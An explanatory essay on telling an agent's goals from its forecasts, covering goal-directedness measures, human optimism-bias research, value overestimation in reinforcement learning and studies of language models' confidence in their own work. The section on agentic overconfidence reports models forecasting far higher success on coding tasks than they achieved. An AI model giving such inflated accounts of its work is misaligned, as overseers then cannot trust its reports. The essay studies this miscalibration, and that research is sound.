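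*Return-conditioned* learning, a machine learning method, provides an example that doesn't depend on active inference. A policy learns to imitate the actions in recorded rounds, with each round's return as an extra input. To get good behaviour later, the user sets this input to a high return, so it acts as a goal. *Dichotomy of Control* (Abbeel, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) points out that this tends to work badly where luck matters. Suppose the recordings come from an agent that pressed half the time. It had pressed in 90% of the rounds in which the door opened, so a policy with a target return of 1 will press 90% of the time and average a return of only 0.82. The paper's method removes information about luck from the input, and the paper shows that the resulting policies are *consistent* with their targets. When the method works, the target is both the goal and an accurate forecast.

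As long as the lever works, the two readings of 0.86 fit everything that happens in the room equally well. The 140 shut doors in a thousand rounds don't distinguish them, because that number is consistent with both a forecast of 0.86 and a goal of 0.86. The readings lead to different predictions only if control fails or someone removes it, as when the cable is cut.

### Evidence of steering

The best defence of the test is that a large policy effect is evidence about the agent's policy. An agent that acted at random would almost never press 950 times in a thousand rounds. If doors open far more often when this agent is around, its policy steers towards open doors or something correlated with them. An observer who trusts the agent's forecasts can learn this without watching any rounds, because given the door's two probabilities, a forecast of 0.86 implies that the agent presses $(0.86 - 0.1)/0.8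 = 95\%$ of the time.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this kind of evidence into a formal score. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For a candidate goal, they take the most random policy at each level of success and find the one that best predicts what the agent does. The score is the improvement over predicting that it acts uniformly at random. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The 95% agent's score for an open door is

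$$\ln 2 + 0.95 \ln 0.95 + 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.49.$$

Its score for the lamp is 0, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that no system is goal-directed towards something it can't affect. But its score for the squeak is also 0.49, because a fairly competent agent that wanted squeaks would press the lever just as often. Its score for a *shut* door is 0.49 too, because the measure treats consistent failure at a goal like consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention a possible correction: making the score negative when the agent does worse than a random policy, so that it has the same sign as the policy effect.

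They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. With a rich enough class of goals, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. They avoid this problem by letting the observer leave the actions out. That precaution fails with the squeak, because the squeak is an event in the room that happens to match the action perfectly.

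Steering is also more impressive when the target is hard to reach by chance. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region of a small grid world in steps and scored the optimal policy each time. The score fell as the region grew, because more policies would have reached it without steering.

The policy effect thus supports the claim that the policy makes an outcome more common than some alternative would, but it isn't evidence about what a number found inside the agent does. The 0.86 might rank outcomes and drive the pressing, or it might sit in a part of the network that has no influence on action. With the passive network, a different system controls all of the behaviour.

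This gap between finding a representation and knowing its role also appears in practice. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids with walls. They trained *probes*, small networks that decode information from a larger network's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. The probes recovered the goal's approximate location, and on average 82.5% of the model's actions were optimal on the decoded maps. Although this suggests that the maps guide behaviour, the model's actions didn't change when the researchers altered the activity at a single layer, at the kind of position that the probes had used. They could change its actions only by intervening in all layers at once, and only at certain other positions. These experiments were preliminary, and the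 model may spread the information over many layers, but they show that a probe can succeed without locating anything that controls the action.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that networks don't encode goals directly. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is rather weak support for such a general claim, since it is hard to identify a task from raw weights and many different weights can perform the same task. But the result is some evidence against expecting a goal to look the same in every network.

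A follower of Dennett could reply that having a goal is just steering, so it makes no sense to ask what the 0.86 really is. That might settle whether the agent has a goal, but it wouldn't make the passive network's forecast a goal. An engineer who hoped to change the agent's behaviour by editing the 0.86 would also still need to know whether the behaviour depends on it.

### Choosing the reference policy

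So far the reference policy has pressed half the time. Other choices give the same agent, with the same accurate forecasts, quite different results.

| Reference policy | Baseline for the door | Door | Squeak | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never presses | 0.10 | +0.76 | +0.95 | 0 |
| Presses 25% of the time | 0.30 | +0.56 | +0.70 | 0 |
| Presses 50% of the time | 0.50 | +0.36 | +0.45 | 0 |
| Presses 95% of the time | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
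| Always presses | 0.90 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0 |

An observer who expects agents to be competent, and so uses the last row, would call this one slightly pessimistic.

What counts as acting at random depends on how the observer lists the actions, so random action, which MacDermott and colleagues use, is less neutral than it may seem. If the list is press, sit, stand and wave, a policy that picks evenly among them will press 25% of the time. This change to the list alone raises the apparent optimism about the door from 0.36 to 0.56.

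*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) builds the comparison into its definition by dividing a policy's probability under a more goal-directed way of generating policies by its probability under a less goal-directed one. The less goal-directed way could be to pick any policy at random, and the more goal-directed way could be to pick a random reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it. Suppose the only policies in the room are always pressing and never pressing. Always pressing has a probability of 1/2 under the first method. It also has a probability of 1/2 under the second, because a random reward is as likely to favour a shut door as an open one. The ratio is 1, so pressing doesn't look goal-directed. If we consider only rewards that favour an open door, the ratio becomes 2.

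The agent's own behaviour can be a better reference than random choice. Arghal and colleagues gave their model a grid with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which led past a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of its attempts. Compared with choosing each path half the time, that is a policy effect of about +0.17, but the model might have favoured that side of the grid anyway. So they also ran it on the same grid without the key, and its routes differed substantially. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which leaves open whether it wanted the key.

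The lamp's zeros don't show that the agent is indifferent to the lamp. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a similar case, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. No route is better than any other, so nobody could tell its search from aimless wandering.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because every measurement depends on the modelling framework. That seems too strong for the policy effect, since two observers who agree on a reference policy will get the same figure from the same counts. But without an agreed reference policy, there is no single amount of apparent optimism.

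People sometimes create a reference policy for themselves. In the experiments in *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, participants made deliberate mistakes and could compare the feedback with what they got when doing their best. If a mistake hardly changes the feedback, they have little control. The difference also depends on how well they usually perform, so a good estimate of control divides it by their usual performance. If the 95% agent deliberately left the lever alone, it would find the door open in 10% of rounds instead of 86%. Dividing the difference of 0.76 by its pressing rate of 0.95 removes the effect of how often it presses and gives 0.8, which is how much a press raises the chance of an open door.

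## How have psychologists separated wishful thinking from real control?

Psychologists who study optimism have also had trouble telling wishful thinking from real control in people. Someone who expects to stay healthy may be thinking wishfully, or may be planning to exercise. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by comparing people's predictions for themselves with their predictions for their peers, and by asking about outcomes that nobody can influence.

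### Comparisons with the average person

Researchers rarely know a particular person's true chance of divorce or a heart attack. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, avoided this problem by asking 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, the students rated themselves more likely to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Any one student could be right, but the group as a whole can't have better chances than its own average, so accurate ratings should balance out.

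This amounts to using the group's average behaviour as the reference policy. Suppose half of a group's agents press the lever 95% of the time and the other half press it 5% of the time. The door opens in 86% of rounds for the frequent pressers and 14% for the others, so the average is 50%. Accurate agents would put themselves 36 percentage points above or below that average, and these policy effects would cancel out across the group. If the group's average estimate is above or below 50%, the difference should therefore come from error.

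Even people who judge their own risk accurately can also seem optimistic if they overestimate other people's risk. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd (2001), in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, note that this overestimate seems to be the larger part of the bias where researchers have compared estimates with actual risks.

Weinstein also found that perceived control affected how optimistic the students were. Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, combined 27 independent samples and found that people who perceived more control over future events showed a greater optimistic bias. The strength of the link varied with participants' nationality, student status and risk status, and with how the researchers measured the bias.

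*Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* reports answers from nearly 8,700 people about COVID-19. They thought they had a fair amount of control over whether they caught the virus, but hardly any over how severe the illness would be. Their comparative optimism averaged 0.80 standard deviations above zero for catching the virus and only 0.35 for severity. The difference in perceived control accounted for only part of this gap. In *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, people were most optimistic about not infecting others and least optimistic about avoiding severe symptoms, and the paper suggests control as one explanation.

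In a 1993 study of car accidents, McKenna asked whether such results show unrealistic optimism or an illusion of control. A general optimist should feel safe both as a driver and as a passenger, whereas someone who overrates his own driving should feel especially safe only when he is driving. But experiments on the illusion of control typically use random events. Collins points out in *The illusion of the illusion of control* that such events allow errors in only one direction, because nobody can believe they have less than no control.

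### When a low estimate is right

People may also have real control and be right about it. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, give the example of lung cancer. The average risk includes both smokers and non-smokers, so non-smokers are generally right to rate their own risk below it. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found that perceived control mainly affects people's estimates of their own risk, rather than of other people's. We would expect this both from accurate forecasters who know their own habits and from people who overrate their control.

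Optimism can also help bring about the outcome people expect. Menon, Kyung and Agrawal (2009) found that people were willing to work harder when they felt more optimistic, compared with others, about situations that gave them more control. An estimate that was too high at first could therefore become correct.

If everyone were accurate, the group's answers should still average zero. Harris and Hahn (2011), in a paper also called *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, objected that in practice they often don't. Harris and colleagues explain why by imagining people who know their own futures. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. The usual scale runs from −3, for much less likely than the average person, to +3, for much more likely. The 6% who will get the disease would choose +3. The other 94% have no risk at all, which is only a little below 6%, so they might choose −1.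 The average answer is

$$0.06 \times 3 + 0.94 \times (-1) = -0.76.$$

Researchers would interpret this as optimism, although nobody made a mistake. The answers would average zero only if each future patient chose a number above 15, but the scale stops at 3. Sampling can add to the problem, because a random sample is more likely to contain too few future patients than too many. If a sample of 100 people contained five of them instead of six, the average would fall to −0.80.

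People who don't know their futures can produce a similar pattern, because they tend to overestimate how common rare events are. Suppose 6% of people will get a disease, but everyone thinks the figure is 20%. Everyone takes a test, which is positive for 80% of those who will get the disease and 20% of those who won't. Everyone updates correctly from 20%, so the 23.6% who test positive put their own risk at 50%, and the rest put theirs at about 6%. The average estimate of personal risk is then about 16%, which is much too pessimistic but looks optimistic next to the 20% they assign to the average person.

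These effects make any rare event, good or bad, seem less likely to happen to oneself than to others. So if they explain the results, people should look pessimistic about rare good events. Harris and colleagues tested this by asking 102 female students to compare their own chances of 40 events with other people's, on a scale from −5 to +5. Their ratings averaged −0.32 for bad events, the usual sign of optimism, but −0.46 for good ones. Perceived frequency explained 58% of the variation between events, perceived control explained another 6%, and desirability explained nothing on its own.

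Other researchers have replied that these statistical effects have only a minimal influence. Chambers and colleagues found that desirability still mattered after they took frequency into account. Harris and colleagues point out that one group of people in that study compared themselves with others and a different group rated the events, while their own students did both. Their result means that a group's below-average ratings for rare bad events are poor evidence of wishful thinking, though it doesn't prove that nobody is optimistic.

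### Outcomes nobody can influence

A runner who wants to win a race will train harder, so her desire gives her a good reason to expect a better result, but a spectator's desire for her to win does not. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, explain that this is why researchers studying wishful thinking use outcomes that participants can't influence. These researchers also vary how much participants want each outcome, because people can be too optimistic for reasons unrelated to desire. For example, a roulette player may expect the ball to land on red because it has just landed on black several times.

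In 1951, Marks introduced the classic experiment, now known as the *marked-card* procedure. She told children what proportion of the cards in a pack had pictures on them and whether drawing a picture would win or lose them a point. Before each draw, she asked whether they expected a picture. When only a tenth of the cards had pictures, almost half the children expected a picture if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a smaller difference, with 61% expecting a marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

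Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples of adults who made yes-or-no predictions in games of chance. The odds of participants predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it as when they didn't. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009), they add that an illusion of control over the cards doesn't seem to be the cause.

When researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead, the effect disappeared for games of chance. Across nine samples, desire changed these judgments by only 0.01 standard deviations. The effect was small, at 0.20, in five samples where people judged less artificial events, such as the results of competitions. So there was good evidence that people predict what they want, but little evidence that wanting an outcome makes them consider it more likely.

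Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, proposed an explanation they called *biased guessing*. Someone who knows that exactly half the cards are blue can only guess whether the next one will be blue. If blue pays a dollar, he may as well guess blue, even if he doesn't think it more likely. They also considered whether the experimenter was giving hints, whether desire made the evidence look stronger, and whether people needed less evidence to predict something they wanted.

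A computer displayed the payoffs so that the experimenter didn't know which card a participant wanted and couldn't give hints. Fifteen students made predictions about 30 decks of ten cards and earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. They predicted a given mark 68.7% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50.0% when it was worth nothing and 38.0% when it would cost them a dollar.

The researchers then attached the same payoffs to the answers to trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion is louder. If desire affected how people weighed evidence, it should have had at least as much effect here, since vague knowledge is easier to distort than a stated number of cards. But the corresponding figures were 57.9%, 54.0% and 52.3%, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The effect returned for questions that gave students nothing to go on, such as which of two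 unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp. For these, the figures were 48.3%, 42.5% and 30.8%. (The effect wasn't significantly larger than it was for ordinary questions in the same experiment, so this part of the evidence is weaker.)

Windschitl and colleagues also varied how students gave their answers. Students who had to choose between two marks picked a given mark 72.3% of the time when it would win them a dollar and 37.7% of the time when it would cost them one. Other students rated that mark's likelihood on a sliding scale, and their average answers in the same two cases were 52.8% and 47.8%. In the last experiment, students gave both a statistical assessment and a hunch for each deck, and their desires affected only the hunches.

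These groups were small, and the answers on the sliding scale may be slightly biased, but biased guessing fits the overall pattern better than the alternatives. It is also a reason to ask agents for a probability rather than a yes or no. If an agent in the room with the lever had to say whether the lamp would light, it could answer yes every time without believing that the probability was above 0.5.

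Harris and colleagues used outcomes outside anyone's control to look for comparative optimism without the statistical problems. They showed students a grid of hospital beds, some of them contaminated with a deadly virus. One group estimated the chance that "you" would be put in a contaminated bed, and the other estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. Both groups saw the same grids, so any difference would have to come from who was at risk. If anything, the estimates for "you" were slightly higher than those for Sarah.

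People may have shown no optimism about an imaginary hospital because they didn't care what happened there, so the researchers later used real money. A player would draw a counter from a bag of six four times, putting it back after each draw. In some conditions, the player would lose £5 if the one red counter came up at least once. On average, participants put the chance of red coming up at 45.7% when £5 was at stake and at 37.2% when nothing was. In an improved version of the experiment, participants thought a loss was more likely for themselves than for someone else, which is the opposite of optimism.

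When drawing the red counter was unwelcome, people estimated the chance at 45.7%, below the true chance of about 52%. They underestimated it even more when they had no reason to care, so wishful thinking can't explain the error. An observer who knew only the first estimate and the true chance might have concluded that people were playing down an outcome they didn't want.

These experiments can't settle McKenna's question, because the participants had no control to overrate. Someone could judge the counters sensibly and still be overconfident about their driving.

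### Using the lamp to test an agent

The lamp can be used to test an artificial agent in the same way that the marked cards are used to test people. Suppose an experimenter makes a lit lamp worth 1, 0 or −1 to the agent, keeps the probability that it lights at 0.5, and asks for a forecast in each case. Because the lever doesn't affect the lamp, the agent's policy can't explain any change in the forecast. If the forecast consistently rose to 0.6 when a lit lamp was worth 1 and fell to 0.4 when it was worth −1, that would be good evidence of a bias towards welcome outcomes.

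A value estimate wouldn't work for this test. When a lit lamp is worth 1, the 95% agent's value rises from 0.86 to 1.36, even if its forecast for the lamp is perfectly accurate.

In the card experiments, the researchers could assume that students wanted to win a dollar, and only had to find out whether this affected the students' expectations. With an agent, an observer may not know what it wants. The agent's forecasts for the lamp may not help to find out, because a goal that works only through action needn't affect forecasts about things the agent can't influence. The passive network, which wants nothing, and an agent that wants the door open can both accurately predict 0.5 for the lamp.

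## When are value estimates really too high?

The 95% agent's estimate settles at 0.86 because the agent keeps pressing at the same rate, sees what follows each choice and learns from those results. In practice, agents often lack one of these advantages. Their policies change during training, they learn from someone else's data, or they update their estimates towards other estimates that are wrong. A value estimate can then be too high, meaning that the agent gets less reward than it predicts.

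### Comparing estimates with fresh rounds

The basic check is to let the agent act. Start it in a state $s$, run its current policy $n$ times, and subtract the average return from the estimate:

$$\text{forecast error}(s) \approx \hat{V}(s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G^{(i)}(s).$$

The average over a hundred rounds at the lever has a standard error of about 0.035, so an accurate estimate of 0.86 could easily look 0.03 too high or too low. Detecting an error of 0.02 at two standard errors would take about 1,200 rounds.

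In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) ran this check on DDPG, an *actor-critic* algorithm for controlling simulated robots. In such algorithms, a critic learns alongside a second network, the actor, which chooses the actions. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high on both robots they tried.

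But a single average can hide large errors. Suppose a critic gives 0.86 to the state in front of the lever and to the states just after the agent presses it or holds back. The correct values are 0.9 after pressing and 0.1 after holding back, so the critic is 0.04 too low in the first case and 0.76 too high in the second. Because the agent presses 95% of the time, these errors average to zero. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls this pattern *value flattening* and reports it as a systematic failure of critics for language-model reasoning. This is a good reason to compare estimates and returns state by state, and separately for early and late stages of a task.

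A critic can also rank actions wrongly. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studied an auction environment where, in fresh rollouts, bidding just above the winning threshold was worth about 15 and bidding below it about 10. In the training run it examined, the critic ranked bidding below the threshold higher, which taught the actor to bid too low.

Training loss is a poor substitute for any of these checks. A critic that gives a value of 5 to every step of a long, empty corridor has no error between one step and the next, so the mistake can show up only at the door at the end. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a network can reach almost zero loss while its values remain arbitrarily wrong. It also cites a 2018 finding that value estimates temporarily spiked by more than 10% in most training runs of the game-playing algorithm DQN on 57 Atari games.

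### Too high for which policy?

A value estimate is inflated only if it is higher than the true value of the policy it is for. Q-learning's estimate of 0.9 for the corridor is for the *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it isn't inflated just because the exploring agent gets 0.86.

*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) defines Q-learning as overestimating only when its estimate exceeds the return of its own greedy policy. By that standard, 0.9 is exactly right and 0.95 would be too high. Someone who switched off exploration before testing the on-policy estimate of 0.86 could make the reverse mistake and think it too low.

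The reward has to match as well. Many Atari agents learn from discounted rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so comparing their value estimates with the on-screen score would be meaningless.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose there are ten levers, and each opens a door with probability 0.9. The agent tries each lever ten times and estimates its probability from how often the door opens. There is a 98.6% chance that at least one lever opens the door all ten times, so the agent's highest estimate will almost always be 1, although the true probability for every lever is 0.9.

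Choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates tends to select one with a large positive error, so the chosen estimate is too high on average. This is called *maximisation bias*. For example, if ten actions all have a true value of 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that the errors needn't be independent or come from any particular source. If $m$ actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero but have a mean squared size of $C > 0$, the highest estimate is too high by at least

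$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

For ten actions and $C = 1$, that is a third. The bias shrinks when one action is clearly better than the rest, because the maximum is then nearly always that action's estimate, which is right on average. With the original lever, pressing is better by 0.8, so a little noise would hardly matter.

Q-learning takes such a maximum at every update. It also updates estimates towards other estimates, which is called *bootstrapping*, so errors spread backwards to earlier states. If the estimate at the lever is correct at 0.86 but each of ten steps along the corridor adds an error of 0.01, the estimate at the start of the corridor is 0.96, which is more than any agent could earn in this room. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.99, the same error at every step would add up to 1.

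Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep network, overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply. But DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating values, and raising all the values by the same amount doesn't change which action is best.

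The remedy, Double DQN, adapts *double Q-learning*, an earlier method that chooses an action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another. With the ten levers, this would mean picking the lever with the best record and trying it ten more times. Those new trials average 0.9, because the luck that got the lever chosen doesn't carry over. Double DQN takes the second set of estimates from an older copy of the same network. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%.

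However, an older copy shares many of the network's errors. Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. Training two value functions on different samples of experience reduced the overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47. Using two entirely separate networks lowered the estimates further, often too far, but the agents improved less, so a less inflated estimate doesn't guarantee a better policy.

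Actor-critic methods have the same problem even without an explicit maximum. Training moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, and some of these have high ratings only because of errors. TD3, the algorithm Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as the target. This can overcorrect: if two critics have independent standard normal errors about an action, the lower estimate averages 0.56 below the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimation to overestimation because an actor avoids actions that look bad, so the error is less likely to spread.

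The lower-of-two rule is still widely used. Ji, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Seizing Serendipity*, describe such double-critic techniques as ubiquitous in modern off-policy algorithms, and *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) also trains on deliberately pessimistic targets. But *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) found that too much pessimism can slow learning considerably, and proposes adjusting the level of pessimism using held-out experience.

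### Actions missing from the data

An agent that can act has some protection against inflated values, because it tries the overrated action and sees the result. Learning *offline*, from records alone, removes this protection. Suppose a new agent learns from the records of an agent that always pressed the lever. The records contain no examples of holding back, and the new agent's network happens to extrapolate a value of 0.95 for it, when the true value is 0.1. The new agent will then hold back. If it could learn from what happened next, it would soon see the door stay shut and lower its estimate. Because it learns only from the records, it will keep predicting 0.95.

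Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. They trained two DDPG agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. Its value estimates stayed stable. The other agent's estimates diverged, and it performed much worse in every trial. A varied dataset of a million steps didn't fix the problem, and neither did data from an expert, since the agent soon came to prefer actions that the expert hadn't taken. Their solution was to restrict the agent to actions resembling those in the data. (World models can be too optimistic about untried actions for a similar reason.)

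Some value estimates have been far too high. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared the value each algorithm predicted for its learned policy with that policy's actual return, using three datasets from a simulated hopping robot.

| Method | Medium-quality data | Mixed data | Medium and expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 2 critics | +26 trillion | +15 million | +3.7 million |
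| Lowest of 20 critics | +885,000 | +2,470 | +24,050 |
| Policy kept close to the data (BEAR) | +4 | +1,399 | +66 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −7 | −11 | −43 |

Each prediction is about the policy that Kumar and colleagues then ran, so these gaps reflect forecast error, not a policy effect. Taking the lowest of several critics' estimates works tolerably well for an agent that can act, but here even twenty critics weren't enough, presumably because they had all learned from the same data and lacked the same information. Conservative Q-learning instead lowers the estimates for actions that the policy favours and raises them for actions in the data. It is designed to keep the estimate of the policy's average value below the true value, but not necessarily the estimate for every action.

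### Critics that fall behind

A critic's estimate can also be too low because the agent improves faster than the critic learns. Suppose the agent that pressed half the time starts pressing 95% of the time. Its true value jumps from 0.5 to 0.86, but with a learning rate of 0.1, the critic's estimate will on average be only 0.73 after ten rounds and 0.82 after twenty. If the true value kept rising by 0.01 per round, the estimate would eventually lag by about 0.1. For the same reason, the estimate would be too high if the policy got worse.

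Ji and colleagues compared the critics of TD3 and a similar algorithm, SAC, with fresh returns from the current policy. The critics' estimates were too high early in training and too low later, even without the lower-of-two rule. They attribute the low estimates to updates that use the current policy's actions, which are often worse than the best actions stored in memory. This would explain estimates below the best possible value, but a critic that predicts the current policy's return should use that policy's actions. A delay in learning seems a better explanation for the gap they measured.

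The same confusion between targets can make a critic's values look too low when they aren't. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports that critics trained with smaller actors give lower values than critics trained with regular ones, and calls this underestimation. But the small actors also performed worse, so some of the difference could correctly reflect their lower returns. To find out, one would have to compare each critic's values with its own actor's returns.

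In *asynchronous* training, a common way of training language models, the model that writes the responses is several updates older than the model that learns from them. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *BRACE* that a critic fitted to these responses converges to the older policy's value. The gap between the two policies' values was largest near the start of a response, where they had the most text left to write differently.

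In the room, reweighting would fix this. With data from the agent that pressed half the time, we count each press $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$ times and each round without a press $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$ times, which gives $0.5 \times 1.9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.86$. But a response contains thousands of choices, and their weights multiply. A factor of 0.99 at each of a thousand steps leaves a weight of about 0.00004, so the final reward hardly counts. Zhao and colleagues therefore reweight only a limited stretch after each position and use the actual reward for the rest. Training remained stable with responses up to 50 updates old.

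### Critics for language models

Many recent language models have no critic. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes how developers instead sample several responses to the same prompt and use their rewards to compute a baseline. This baseline is a small rollout check of how well the current policy does on that prompt, but it doesn't provide a value for each point within a response.

One reason for dropping critics is that they are hard to train. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that critics' error didn't fall reliably as the models got larger and depended heavily on the random seed. It proposes a replacement that reasons in text before giving an estimate.

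A critic's estimates also depend on how it is initialised. Developers often start with a *reward model*, which scores finished responses. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that this biased the *advantage*, roughly how much better things turn out than the critic estimated, upwards at early positions. A critic whose early estimates were too low would produce this pattern. The paper proposes training the critic on complete returns, with the policy held fixed, before normal training starts. *VAPO* (2025) adopted this method for long reasoning tasks.

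A critic that is accurate for the initial policy may soon become less accurate as the policy changes. In *S3AC* (2026), a critic pretrained on responses from policies of different strengths was more accurate early in training than one pretrained only on responses from the initial policy. The gap narrowed as the second critic caught up. We would expect this if the policy had moved away from the second critic's pretraining data, although more varied data could also help in other ways.

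*TPPO* (2026) tested critics against fresh continuations from different positions in a response. Its method, which models how value changes along the response, was more accurate than a standard critic at every position, but its error still grew towards the end. This differs from the delay that Zhao and colleagues measured at the start, and averaging over whole responses would mix the two.

Training against a critic can also expose errors that no one had noticed. In *Unlocking the Critic*, a policy trained to raise a frozen critic's score at first did better than one trained the ordinary way, then lost its gains. The score depended partly on a response's length, so the policy could raise the score without answering better. Correcting for length and reducing the score to a yes-or-no verdict prevented this.

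### Language models' forecasts of their own success

Language models can also output a probability of success as ordinary text. Such a forecast resembles a value estimate for a task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, but training may never have moved it closer to the model's actual success rate.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and other copies estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt. The forecasters could read the files but couldn't run the tests.

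| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Forecast three quarters through | Forecast for the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The forecasts for finished work were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. They fell during the attempt, and Claude's fell below its actual success rate. But the forecasts fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for attempts that failed. Gemini's forecasts before starting averaged 99%.

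Forecasts should be calibrated, but they should also distinguish likely successes from likely failures. A model that answered 35% for every task would be perfectly calibrated on average if it succeeded 35% of the time, but we couldn't use its forecasts to decide which tasks to check. Kaddour and colleagues also measured how often a random success got a higher forecast than a random failure, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The three models scored only 0.51 to 0.58 on finished work. Their forecasts before the attempt scored slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, though the differences weren't statistically significant.

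Asking the forecaster to look for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24. For GPT, this just lowered the forecasts for good and bad work alike. Statistically rescaling GPT's original forecasts reduced the error much further, to 0.01.

The models were overconfident about other models' work as well as their own. GPT rated its own work 23 points higher than other models' work, while Gemini rated GPT's work 19 points higher than its own. A tendency to accept plausible-looking code would explain overconfidence in both cases without wishful thinking.

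Other studies also found that models overestimate their success. Kaddour and colleagues cite concurrent work by Barkan and colleagues (2025), in which every model tested was overconfident about coding tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing a task in a computer terminal from its description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average forecast was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the models' forecasts fell by less than their success rates, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

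Training can make these forecasts more useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating a confidence that matched the eventual outcome, much as a critic learns from returns. In a text-based household environment, the agent learned to recognise early which tasks it would fail, and its performance didn't drop. But it didn't learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

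## Why is seeing an action different from forcing it?

A prediction can be too favourable even without noise, delay or missing data. A model that has learned perfectly from unlimited records of an agent can still be wrong about what would happen if someone made the agent act differently, because the agent's own choices often carry information about its situation that forced choices don't.

### Conditioning and intervening

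In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain the difference with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both how long a farmer's sprinkler runs and how much it rains. If the farmer notices that the sprinkler has been on for ten minutes, she can infer something about the season, and therefore about the rain, but if she turns it on for ten minutes herself, she learns nothing about the season or the rain.

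*Conditioning* on an action means looking only at the cases in which it occurred. *Intervening* means setting the action from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. Pearl's *do-operator* marks an intervention. If $u$ stands for circumstances that may affect both the action $a$ and the outcome $y$, then

$$P(y \mid a) = \sum_u P(u \mid a)\,P(y \mid a, u), \qquad P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_u P(u)\,P(y \mid a, u).$$

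The two formulas differ only in how they weight the circumstances. Conditioning uses how common each circumstance is when the action occurs, while intervening uses how common it is overall.

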